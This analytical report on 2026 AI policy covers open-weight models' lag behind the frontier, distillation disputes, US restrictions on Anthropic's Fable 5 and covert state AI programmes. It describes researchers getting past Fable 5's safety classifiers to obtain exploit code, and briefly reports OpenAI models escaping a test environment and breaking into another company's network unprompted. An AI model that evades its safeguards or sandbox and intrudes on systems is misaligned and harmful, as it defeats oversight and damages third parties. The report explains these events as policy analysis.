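The difference between results on public and private tests is a reason for caution about all the other figures. Developers can train a model to do well on a test they have seen, and the questions may end up in its training data by accident. If this happens more often with open-weight models, or raises their scores more, estimates based on public tests make them look closer to their rivals than they are.

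The hacking gap may have widened during 2026. AISI's estimate of four to seven months was down from the six to ten months it had measured for most of 2025, but it warned that open models might not match the big jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Epoch AI's later figure is consistent with that warning, though the two groups use different tests, so the comparison is only suggestive. Moonshot also deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so a model can trail in hacking because its developer chose to limit it.

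All these estimates leave out unreleased models, as Raschka notes of his own. If Fable 5.1 was in internal use for six weeks before its release, for example, Kimi's lag on 3 December would grow to about four and a half months.

Open-weight models also aren't equally accessible to everyone. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte each. That is far more than the memory of a home computer's graphics chip. Models small enough to fit on such a chip lag the frontier by a year or less, according to a 2025 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

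### How followers catch up

Followers save money by learning from others' work and not starting from scratch each time. The leading American companies publish little, but open-weight developers can still read one another's papers and study one another's models.

They can also improve a model without repeating the most expensive stage of training. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said all of GLM-5.3's gains came from further training of the model it had used for GLM-5.2. Moonshot similarly built K3.1 Pro on Kimi K3, with much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked.

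The disputed method is distillation, in which a follower trains its model on a stronger model's answers. On 8 September 2026 the NSA and other US agencies warned that six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, were carrying out "industrial-scale" distillation of American frontier models. Under NSPM-11, agencies already had instructions to help American companies defend themselves against it. Anthropic routes some suspicious Fable 5 requests to an older model, so anyone trying to distil Fable 5 trains partly on weaker answers.

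Moonshot has replied that Kimi K3's improvement came from its own changes to the model's design. In the Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, She Zongming (2026) adds that K3.1 Pro improved even after American companies had strengthened their defences. At talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using it to build a competitor.

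She Zongming's argument is weaker than it looks, because Moonshot could have trained K3.1 Pro on answers it had collected before the defences were in place. A company can also distil another company's model while redesigning its own. But distillation alone is unlikely to account for K3.1 Pro, because a model that only copied others would normally perform worse than they do. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis scored the model above Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, and below only Claude Opus 5.5.

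There is little public evidence against particular companies. Researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of two American models, and Z.ai did not respond, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Reuters reported in November that one American official considered distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view seems more likely because followers can gain a lot from further training. If the official is right, American companies could widen the gap just by guarding their models better.

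### Training on scattered computers

Some developers have tried to train models without a large data centre by spreading the work over many sites. Chips that train a model together normally exchange results after every small step, and internet connections are far too slow for that. The usual solution is for each site to train its own copy of the model for a while and then exchange compressed summaries of what has changed with the other sites.

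In November 2024 the company Prime Intellect finished training INTELLECT-1 this way, on computers in several countries. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for every word fragment in the training data. INTELLECT-1 had 10 billion weights and was trained on a trillion fragments, so it took about 6 × 10^22 operations. In 2026 the Templar project trained Covenant-72B, which had 72 billion weights, on about 1.1 trillion fragments, which took nearly 5 × 10^23 operations.

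That is eight times as much computing, but it's still about 200 times less than the 10^26 operations at which California's law on frontier models starts to apply. The contributors mostly used expensive data-centre chips, so these runs don't show that volunteers with home computers could do the same. Scattered training is a long way from producing a frontier model, but it does prove that an open project can produce a useful model without a single owner. Such a project would be hard for a government or company to shut down.

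### Openness as a company's decision

The open frontier depends largely on what five companies choose to release: Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Amazon. Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro for nearly two weeks before it published the weights. Until then, outsiders had only the company's promise to release them, which it could have broken.

If it had done so, the best open-weight model in December would have been between three and six months behind, since Amazon's Ergo was already out. One company's decision could have almost doubled the lag. People would still have the older models, but those fall behind quickly.

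Companies have reasons to keep releasing open models. Free weights attract developers, and a company that isn't in the lead has less to lose by giving its model away, though this second reason weakens as the company catches up. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert considers the long-term future of open models more a question of economics than of ability. He also thinks closed developers may pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, which a company can't easily collect from people who run its model on their own machines.

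## How are governments restricting access to frontier models?

No US federal law requires a company to get permission before it releases an AI model. But in 2026 the US government forced two of Anthropic's models off the market for almost three weeks and persuaded OpenAI to hold back one of its models for nearly two weeks. It used a private letter and private requests, and it has not published the standards it will use next time. China drafted its own export controls in October.

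### Executive Order 14409

Anthropic imposed the year's first restriction itself when it limited Mythos Preview to chosen partners in April, in an arrangement for defensive cybersecurity called Project Glasswing. Officials then worked on a policy for such models, with Anthropic's help, and on 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out a process with four steps:

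1. The NSA and other agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets that definition. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
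4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

Under this process the NSA could have a frontier model weeks before the public. The test covers only hacking, so a model whose only danger was its knowledge of biology would not qualify.

Trump's order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order gives companies no rights that they could enforce in court. The statement also limits only what officials may do under that section, not under other laws, and the Commerce Department used another law ten days after the order.

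### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. The public version, Fable 5, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

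According to David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Rozenshtein (2026) reports both this account and the company's in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to have a licence before letting foreign nationals anywhere in the world use two of its models, including Fable 5. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by News Times. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, three days after Fable 5 went on sale.

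The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic described the software flaws that Fable had found as minor and already known. It later gave the same tasks to other models, and every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration code. A foreign attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could therefore have used another model to write this code.

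The government's case rests on more than that one demonstration. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards keep the public from using those skills, and someone who bypasses them harmlessly once may cause harm the next time. Anthropic had itself warned that someone would probably find a "universal jailbreak" eventually, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour.

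Anthropic replied that every company's safeguards have narrow gaps, so requiring the withdrawal of any model with such a gap would stop almost all releases. That seems right, and the public evidence about the Amazon finding also favours Anthropic, though nearly all of it comes from the company itself. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models and had based the letter on one (S&P Global, 2026). Outsiders have not seen that assessment. Kessler also said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to.

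Lutnick eased the controls on 26 June. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and agencies, along with Anthropic's foreign staff, could use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described what it had changed. A new classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. The company made four commitments to the government:

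- to give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help test them;
- to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to show them its reports on misuse before publishing them;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- to work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

The first of these is close to what the executive order had asked companies to do voluntarily. Anthropic might have agreed to it anyway, since it had been letting the government test its models for nearly two years, but it is hard to call a promise voluntary when the company makes it to get its main product back. Anthropic also reported that CAISI, the government's testing centre, had examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's testers thought well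 of the safeguards that the Commerce Department had treated as inadequate.

### GPT-5.6 and the partner lists

On 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the controls, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. OpenAI had shown officials what the model could do, and they had asked it to limit the release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 8 July the administration approved a broad launch.

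OpenAI had received no order, but it had just seen Anthropic lose two products. Fear of the same outcome may not be the whole explanation, because a source told Axios that OpenAI had already been working with officials on the release before Anthropic switched off its models.

Later in July the government reportedly took more control over who gets early access to models. Anthropic had chosen the Glasswing partners itself, and OpenAI had chosen those in its similar programme, Daybreak. According to CNBC's sources, both lists now needed government approval through a new clearinghouse called Gold Eagle (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). The White House replied that participation was voluntary.

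### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework for reviewing models at the start of August, and on 4 August White House staff went through it with selected companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The test and the threshold are classified, and the White House decided not to publish the framework, although it is unclassified. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) quotes an official as saying of unclassified material, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

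People who attended the briefings described parts of it to Axios. It covers only closed models that have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either term. The executive order does not exclude open models. During the 30-day review, the model has to stay in a high-security environment that logs everyone who uses the model.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release rather than early versions, so the review would reveal little about what a company is using internally. The government might learn of a model like Mythos Preview only after the company's staff had been using it for weeks.

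Critics on the left and right want the text published. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours big companies, which have read the rules, over open-source developers, most of whom have not. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objected that outsiders would not learn the criteria, who the trusted partners are or the reasons for any decision. There is a reasonable case for hiding the test, since a developer that knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, but that doesn't justify hiding how a company can appeal.

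Five Democratic U.S. senators sent the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) on 3 August, asking about appeals, among other things. They accepted that the danger was real. In July, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into another company's network without being told to. But the senators called the government's response ad hoc and unpredictable, and wanted Congress to write the rules.

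The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked whether it would stop companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect safety testing, because Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's launch.

The White House has been more open about a separate set of pledges, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September after meeting Trump. On 3 December it published deadlines for them. By the end of that month, each company should form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are still voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The Director of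 National Intelligence leads the task force that negotiated the deadlines, so an intelligence official now oversees much of the policy.

### Is using a model over the internet an export?

The Commerce Department can control a new technology by publishing a rule and inviting comments, but an "is informed" letter is much faster. Officials use it to tell one company privately that it immediately needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The department has regularly used these letters to stop chip companies from supplying certain Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented, because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

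Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The second is an odd basis for the rule because the rule also applied to Canadians.

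Lawyers also disagree about what Anthropic was supposed to have exported. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, considered three possibilities.

Export law applies most naturally to a model's weights, because they are the technology itself. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on them would affect only foreign employees, perhaps including some of the people needed to repair the safeguards.

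Export controls might also apply to the model's answers, such as instructions for building a cyberweapon, because they cover information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that Lutnick restricted the models without identifying any kind of answer as controlled. Most of the answers he was worried about did not exist yet, and Commerce had decided in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release of it.

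Lutnick chose the last possibility, that access to a running model is itself an export. This contradicts three Commerce opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treated the use of software over the internet as a service if the customer receives neither technology nor source code. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on the department's website. In January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce power over this kind of access. The bill doesn't prove that Commerce lacked this power, since Congress sometimes spells out a power that an agency already has, but together with the three opinions it makes the government's position look weak. The government's best argument is that customers can copy a model's abilities through distillation.

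Other laws would have done little to restrict access. The Biden administration had put model weights on the export control list, but the Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025. Sanctions law covers some cloud services sold to Russia, but it exempts "informational materials", which may include model output.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the letter. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers and that the exemption for informational materials protected the models. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may have nothing left to decide, much as the encryption cases ended early when the government retreated. The next company to receive such a letter may therefore have to obey it without knowing whether it is lawful.

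### Licensing in fact?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the government now acts like a licensing authority. Officials set the standard a model must meet and decide who gets it early and when the public may have it. The think tank says this starkly contradicts the clause in which Trump denied creating a licence. There may be no legal contradiction, since the clause covers only one section of the order and the June letter relied on export law.

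Kessler's testimony is better evidence for the think tank's claim. A congressman asked what would make the next company come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's process. A company may decline a review, but it then risks losing its foreign customers, and in practice all its customers.

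Companies have kept releasing new models despite the reviews. OpenAI has since launched GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic has launched newer versions of Fable. A formal licensing system might suit the companies better than the reviews, because it would normally include published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal.

Although the two sides argue about licensing, their positions are close. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June, before the letter arrived, that the government should have the power to block a model that poses unacceptable risks. The Center for American Progress also accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily. Both want Congress to grant the power, with public rules and protection against favouritism. Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

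Favouritism is a particular worry because of an older dispute. In February the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but on 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026), and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

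That reasoning could apply to almost any AI company, since all of them can change the models they sell. A government that wants better terms from a developer could threaten it with this label as well as with export controls. Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the threat was especially serious for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public.

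The evidence that the June letter was itself retaliation is mixed. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right about Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other companies' models. But two weeks later the government asked OpenAI, with which it had no such quarrel, to limit GPT-5.6. Worry about hacking probably explains why the government acted, and its bad relationship with Anthropic may explain why it gave Anthropic an order but made a request to OpenAI.

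### The encryption controls, compared

The government has tried to keep software from foreigners before. The table compares the limits on exported encryption with the American controls of 2026.

| | Encryption, 1992–2000 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What foreigners could not buy | Mass-market American software with long keys | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for 19 days |
| Who had to obey | Every company and programmer in the country | One company, named in a letter |
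| What developers knew in advance | Which key lengths would get quick approval | Very little, because the threshold is classified |
| Whether officials could recall a released product | No | Yes, if it runs only on the company's computers |
| What foreigners could use instead | 805 products from 35 other countries, by 1999 | Open-weight models about three to seven months behind |

In both cases the government restricted software based on secret evidence, and companies responded by making two versions. Netscape divided its versions by country, whereas Anthropic gives Mythos only to organisations that have passed a check.

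The biggest difference from the encryption controls is that the product can be recalled. Nobody could take PGP back from the people who had downloaded it, but Anthropic ended access to Fable 5 around the world in an evening, because its customers had never had the weights. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that access to a capability crosses the border while the technology stays in the United States. This makes the control very effective and very blunt. The encryption rules never stopped Americans from using strong encryption, whereas the June letter cut Americans off from both models too.

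Officials can switch off a closed model, but they can't stop others from catching up. The encryption limits caused years of delay, but if open-weight models stay only as far behind as they are now, a ban on a closed American model would deny foreigners its abilities for only a few months.

A ban may also send customers to Chinese developers. The five senators reported that one Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the June letter, though share prices move for many reasons. They also gave a more convincing example from July, when OpenAI's models broke into a company's network and the victim had to use a Chinese model to investigate because the safeguards on American ones hindered the investigation.

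### China's draft controls

How long such a ban would work depends partly on the Chinese government, since most of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies. On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on computers abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or an app. Lutnick had treated that kind of use as an export.

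The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, so it would not affect Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3. The ministry promises simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that a company might still need a licence to publish the weights of a new restricted model. The ministry also says most AI technology will stay freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

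Moonshot and Z.ai can go on publishing as before if the licences are a formality. If officials start refusing licences, the best open models would be closer to the level of the American open-weight models, which are further behind.

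## Could a state build the most capable AI in secret?

A state could probably hide what a large AI programme had achieved, but it would struggle to hide the programme itself. To overtake the leading companies, it would need so many chips that buying, powering and cooling them unnoticed would be hard. The main exception is a programme that starts from a company's finished model, because it needs far less computing.

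### Three routes

A government could build everything itself, take over or merge existing companies, or train a company's model further inside a classified laboratory.

A state that built everything itself would need about as much computing power as the best-equipped company. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that Google has about 15% of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI 5% to 10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. If each is roughly equivalent to one NVIDIA H100, the chip researchers use as a unit of computing power, Google has the equivalent of about three million H100s.

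Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a data centre in Nebraska with an estimated 199,000 H100-equivalents. It uses 237 megawatts and cost about $9 billion. At those rates, three million H100-equivalents would take 3.6 gigawatts and $136 billion. In May, the White House approved a secret $9 billion request for chips for American spy agencies. That would pay for one data centre like the one in Omaha, but not for a programme that could rival Google.

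A merger would avoid most of this cost, because the companies already have the chips. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated for Epoch AI how much computing an American project could have by the end of 2027:

1. They assumed that the government would pool private companies' chips and spend about as large a share of national income as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. Today that would be $122 billion or $244 billion a year.
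2. Extending the trend in NVIDIA's sales, they found that the project could have about 27 million H100-equivalents.
3. Running these for 100 days would allow about 3 × 10^29 arithmetic operations. Their overall estimate for the project was a little lower, at 2 × 10^29, which is 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-4.
4. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption. Gas-fired plants already planned for 2027 could supply that much.

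The power estimate assumes that chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year. At Omaha's current efficiency, 27 million H100-equivalents would need 32 gigawatts. Berg and Ho also assumed strong political support and no war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. They warned that a training run this large would first need a series of smaller test runs, which take time regardless of funding. Even without new power plants, pooling existing chips would give the largest American project four to five times the computing power it would otherwise have.

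A government could also buy part of a company. In August 2025 the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, and talk of further stakes in American companies continued in 2026. The Intel stake came with no board seat or special right to information. A similar stake in an AI developer would give the government a share of the profits, but not access to the model's weights or control over research.

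Further training is much cheaper than either of the other routes. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that turning its V3 model into the reasoning model R1 cost about $294,000 in computing, using 512 chips. The leading companies now spend far more on this stage, but an agency could still do a lot with 10,000 chips, which would fit in one of the high-security computing centres that President Trump's June memorandum proposed. The agency would need the model's weights, so the company that built the model would have to cooperate or somebody would have to steal them.

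| | Build everything | Merge companies | Train a company's model further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | About 3 million to match Google | Up to 27 million by the end of 2027 | Perhaps 10,000 |
| Electricity | 3.6 gigawatts | 7.4 gigawatts | About 10 megawatts |
| Staff | Hundreds to thousands of researchers, and many builders | The companies' own, once they have security clearance | Perhaps dozens, with help from the company |
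| Time | Several years | Months to pool the chips, then about 100 days of training | Weeks to months |

Berg and Ho did not estimate staff numbers, so those figures are rough. OpenAI credited 287 of its own people with work on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with work on its first Gemini models.

A state seems most likely to get a secret lead by further training a company's model. The state's version would start out as capable as the company's, and training on intercepted messages or classified exploits could make it better at a particular job. But the company would keep improving its own model, so the state would have to repeat the training with every new version or fall behind in general ability.

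### Hiding a gigawatt

At Omaha's rates, a secret one-gigawatt government data centre would hold about 840,000 H100-equivalents and cost $38 billion. It could perform about 9 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, based on scaling down Berg and Ho's figure for 27 million chips. That is more than 20 times as many as it took to train the largest model they knew of in mid-2025. The site would have about 4% of the world's AI chips, slightly less than OpenAI's share, so it would be a serious competitor but not an obvious leader.

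The government would first have to buy the chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips, and only three firms make the fast memory these chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could name the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips. They think researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. The secret site would therefore need most of the world's untraced chips.

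Smugglers have already moved chips on that scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total. The research group C4ADS (2026) found that sellers bundled restricted chips into larger contracts and routed them through companies without the usual credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. If officials had collected 660,000 H100s in one place, they would need about 860 megawatts to run them. But smugglers supply many buyers, and companies that paid for scarce chips would not willingly give them up.

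A government buying from its own country's companies would find this easier. It could pay a cloud provider for an ordinary-looking data centre and move in later, but the provider's staff would know about the arrangement.

Electricity is harder to disguise. One gigawatt is more than a sixth of New York City's average consumption, and a data centre draws it steadily. Utility records would show the load, but foreign inspectors would need the government's cooperation to see them. A site could also generate its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that some aircraft carriers have reactors that produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, so covert generation may be possible. A gigawatt would take several of them. The government could instead put the chips in a steelworks that already draws a great deal of power, but it would have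 to stop making steel there.

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, which has to leave the building. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling equipment in satellite images, counts the units and fans, and estimates from that how much power a site uses. Epoch AI's public map covers only about 15% of the world's AI computing power, so a site's absence from it proves little. Intelligence agencies have better satellites and more analysts than Epoch AI does.

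Building underwater would eliminate the visible cooling equipment. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a frontier-scale underwater site might be impossible to detect once it was running. Satellite monitoring of shipyards and the small fleet of cable-laying vessels would probably reveal it earlier, and according to the paper, a government trying to evade a treaty would have much easier methods.

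The absence of well-known researchers might also give the project away. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that tens of thousands of people worldwide have skills relevant to frontier AI. If 300 of the best stopped answering email, their colleagues would notice. But missing papers would be a weaker clue than they were when Flerov inferred the American bomb project from them, because physicists normally published their work, while the leading AI companies already keep most of their methods secret. A secret project will also need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the research.

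### How likely is detection?

No published study estimates the chance of detecting a secret state AI programme under today's conditions. The closest estimates come from research on whether countries could verify a treaty limiting AI.

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how the visible signs of a data centre fade as it gets smaller.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What a satellite can see | If nobody is hiding it |
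|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers on an unusually small building | Mostly detectable |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Hard to detect |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Nothing distinctive, since it fits in a 12-metre container | Practically undetectable |

Koopmanschap and Barten draw the line at 10 megawatts partly because of a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer. His image-recognition program found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it, though the sample was very small. They think nobody could rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents that a government had deliberately hidden, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. The one-gigawatt example is more than eight times the size of a site with 100,000.

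In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to monitor each other's AI data centres. The team estimated with 80% confidence that if China prepared for a year before the deal, it could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes this range, and the post itself says that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

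Even at the top of that range, the secret project would have less than a tenth of Google's current share. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the team calculated that a project with the hidden 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to reach an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, also wrote some of Plan A, so his post is not an independent check. The calculation also assumes that both countries control the supply of new chips and slow down research on better training methods. Without such a deal, a secret programme could keep buying chips and use whatever methods others publish.

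People are the other main source of evidence. Scher lists 28 ways to check whether a country is obeying a ban on AI research. The most promising for secret projects is rewarding whistleblowers. He suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to informants' families, which could be especially useful in countries where whistleblowers would otherwise have to leave relatives behind.

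### Buildings are visible, results aren't

Outsiders who find a data centre still do not know what it is for, because one that trains a secret model looks the same from above as one that serves customers. Epoch AI can estimate the power, cost and chips of Google's Omaha data centre, but it says its view that Google DeepMind uses the site is speculative. Outsiders would therefore have little chance of learning from a satellite picture what a ministry's model could do.

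New methods are easier to hide than data centres. According to a study Scher cites, researchers developed about half of the technical advances behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Nobody can find every group of eight chips. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large models, so a secret laboratory would eventually need a big computer to test which ones were worth using.

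Better hardware will also make detection harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If that continued, computing that takes a gigawatt today would need about 95 megawatts in five years. In ten years it would need about 9 megawatts, just under the size that satellites can reliably find. Better training methods would also reduce the computing needed.

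A state could also divide the work between sites. Clark (2025) reported in *Import AI 398* that Google DeepMind had found a way to train a model across separate data centres with about a hundredth of the usual communication between them. A one-gigawatt project could then use 100 sites of ten megawatts each. Each site would be close to the smallest size that can be detected, but the state would still have to buy the same number of chips and trust the staff at all 100 sites.

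These trends help a secret programme reach a fixed level of capability more than they help it take the lead. If a new method lets the programme train a model with a tenth of the computing power, rivals who learn the method can train a far larger model with the chips they already have. In ten years a state might secretly build a model as capable as today's best and still be far behind. It could take the lead only if it discovered a much better method and kept it secret.

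### Thieves and insiders

Even an undetected programme could lose its lead if someone stole its model's weights. Kimi K3's compressed weights, for example, take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fit on an ordinary portable drive. Copying them over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about three hours. If the connection were limited to 10 kilobits per second, copying them would take 35 years. A company with millions of customers cannot restrict all its outgoing traffic that much, but a secret programme with a few hundred users might be able to. It would still have to stop staff from carrying the weights out on a drive.

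Belfield (2024) noted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no AI company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, at which a developer can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff. Stopping a hostile state requires the fourth or fifth level. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI called the leading American laboratories "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has spies inside them. The public evidence doesn't settle this very strong claim.

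Their report takes no position on whether the United States should start a government project, according to Time's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. It describes one theft and one attempted act of sabotage at American data centres, and argues that a project begun in existing buildings could fail because of their weaknesses. The Harrises recommend:

- removing parts that a hostile country could have tampered with from the supply chain;
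- vetting staff and watching for insiders who might leak or steal;
- tightening security at the laboratories;
- building new data centres with protection designed in from the start;
- using counterintelligence to find spies and mislead them.

A merger would make the insider problem worse by giving more people access to the same secrets. If, for illustration, each member of staff had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking in a given year, independently of the others, a programme with 300 people would have a 74% chance of getting through the year without a leak, and one with 3,000 would have a 5% chance. However, Biopreparat kept its secret with about 30,000 staff, partly because most of them did not know the whole story and a Soviet citizen who talked could expect severe punishment.

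*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* adds that the temptation to leak grows with the importance of the secret, and that Chinese intelligence would probably discover a major American breakthrough anyway. An American programme might therefore stay hidden from the American public for longer than from the Chinese government, the main target of the secrecy.

### Did Washington start a Manhattan Project?

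In 2024 several people expected or wanted the US government to take over AI development. That November the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence its top recommendation. It argued that the United States was in a race with China and should win.

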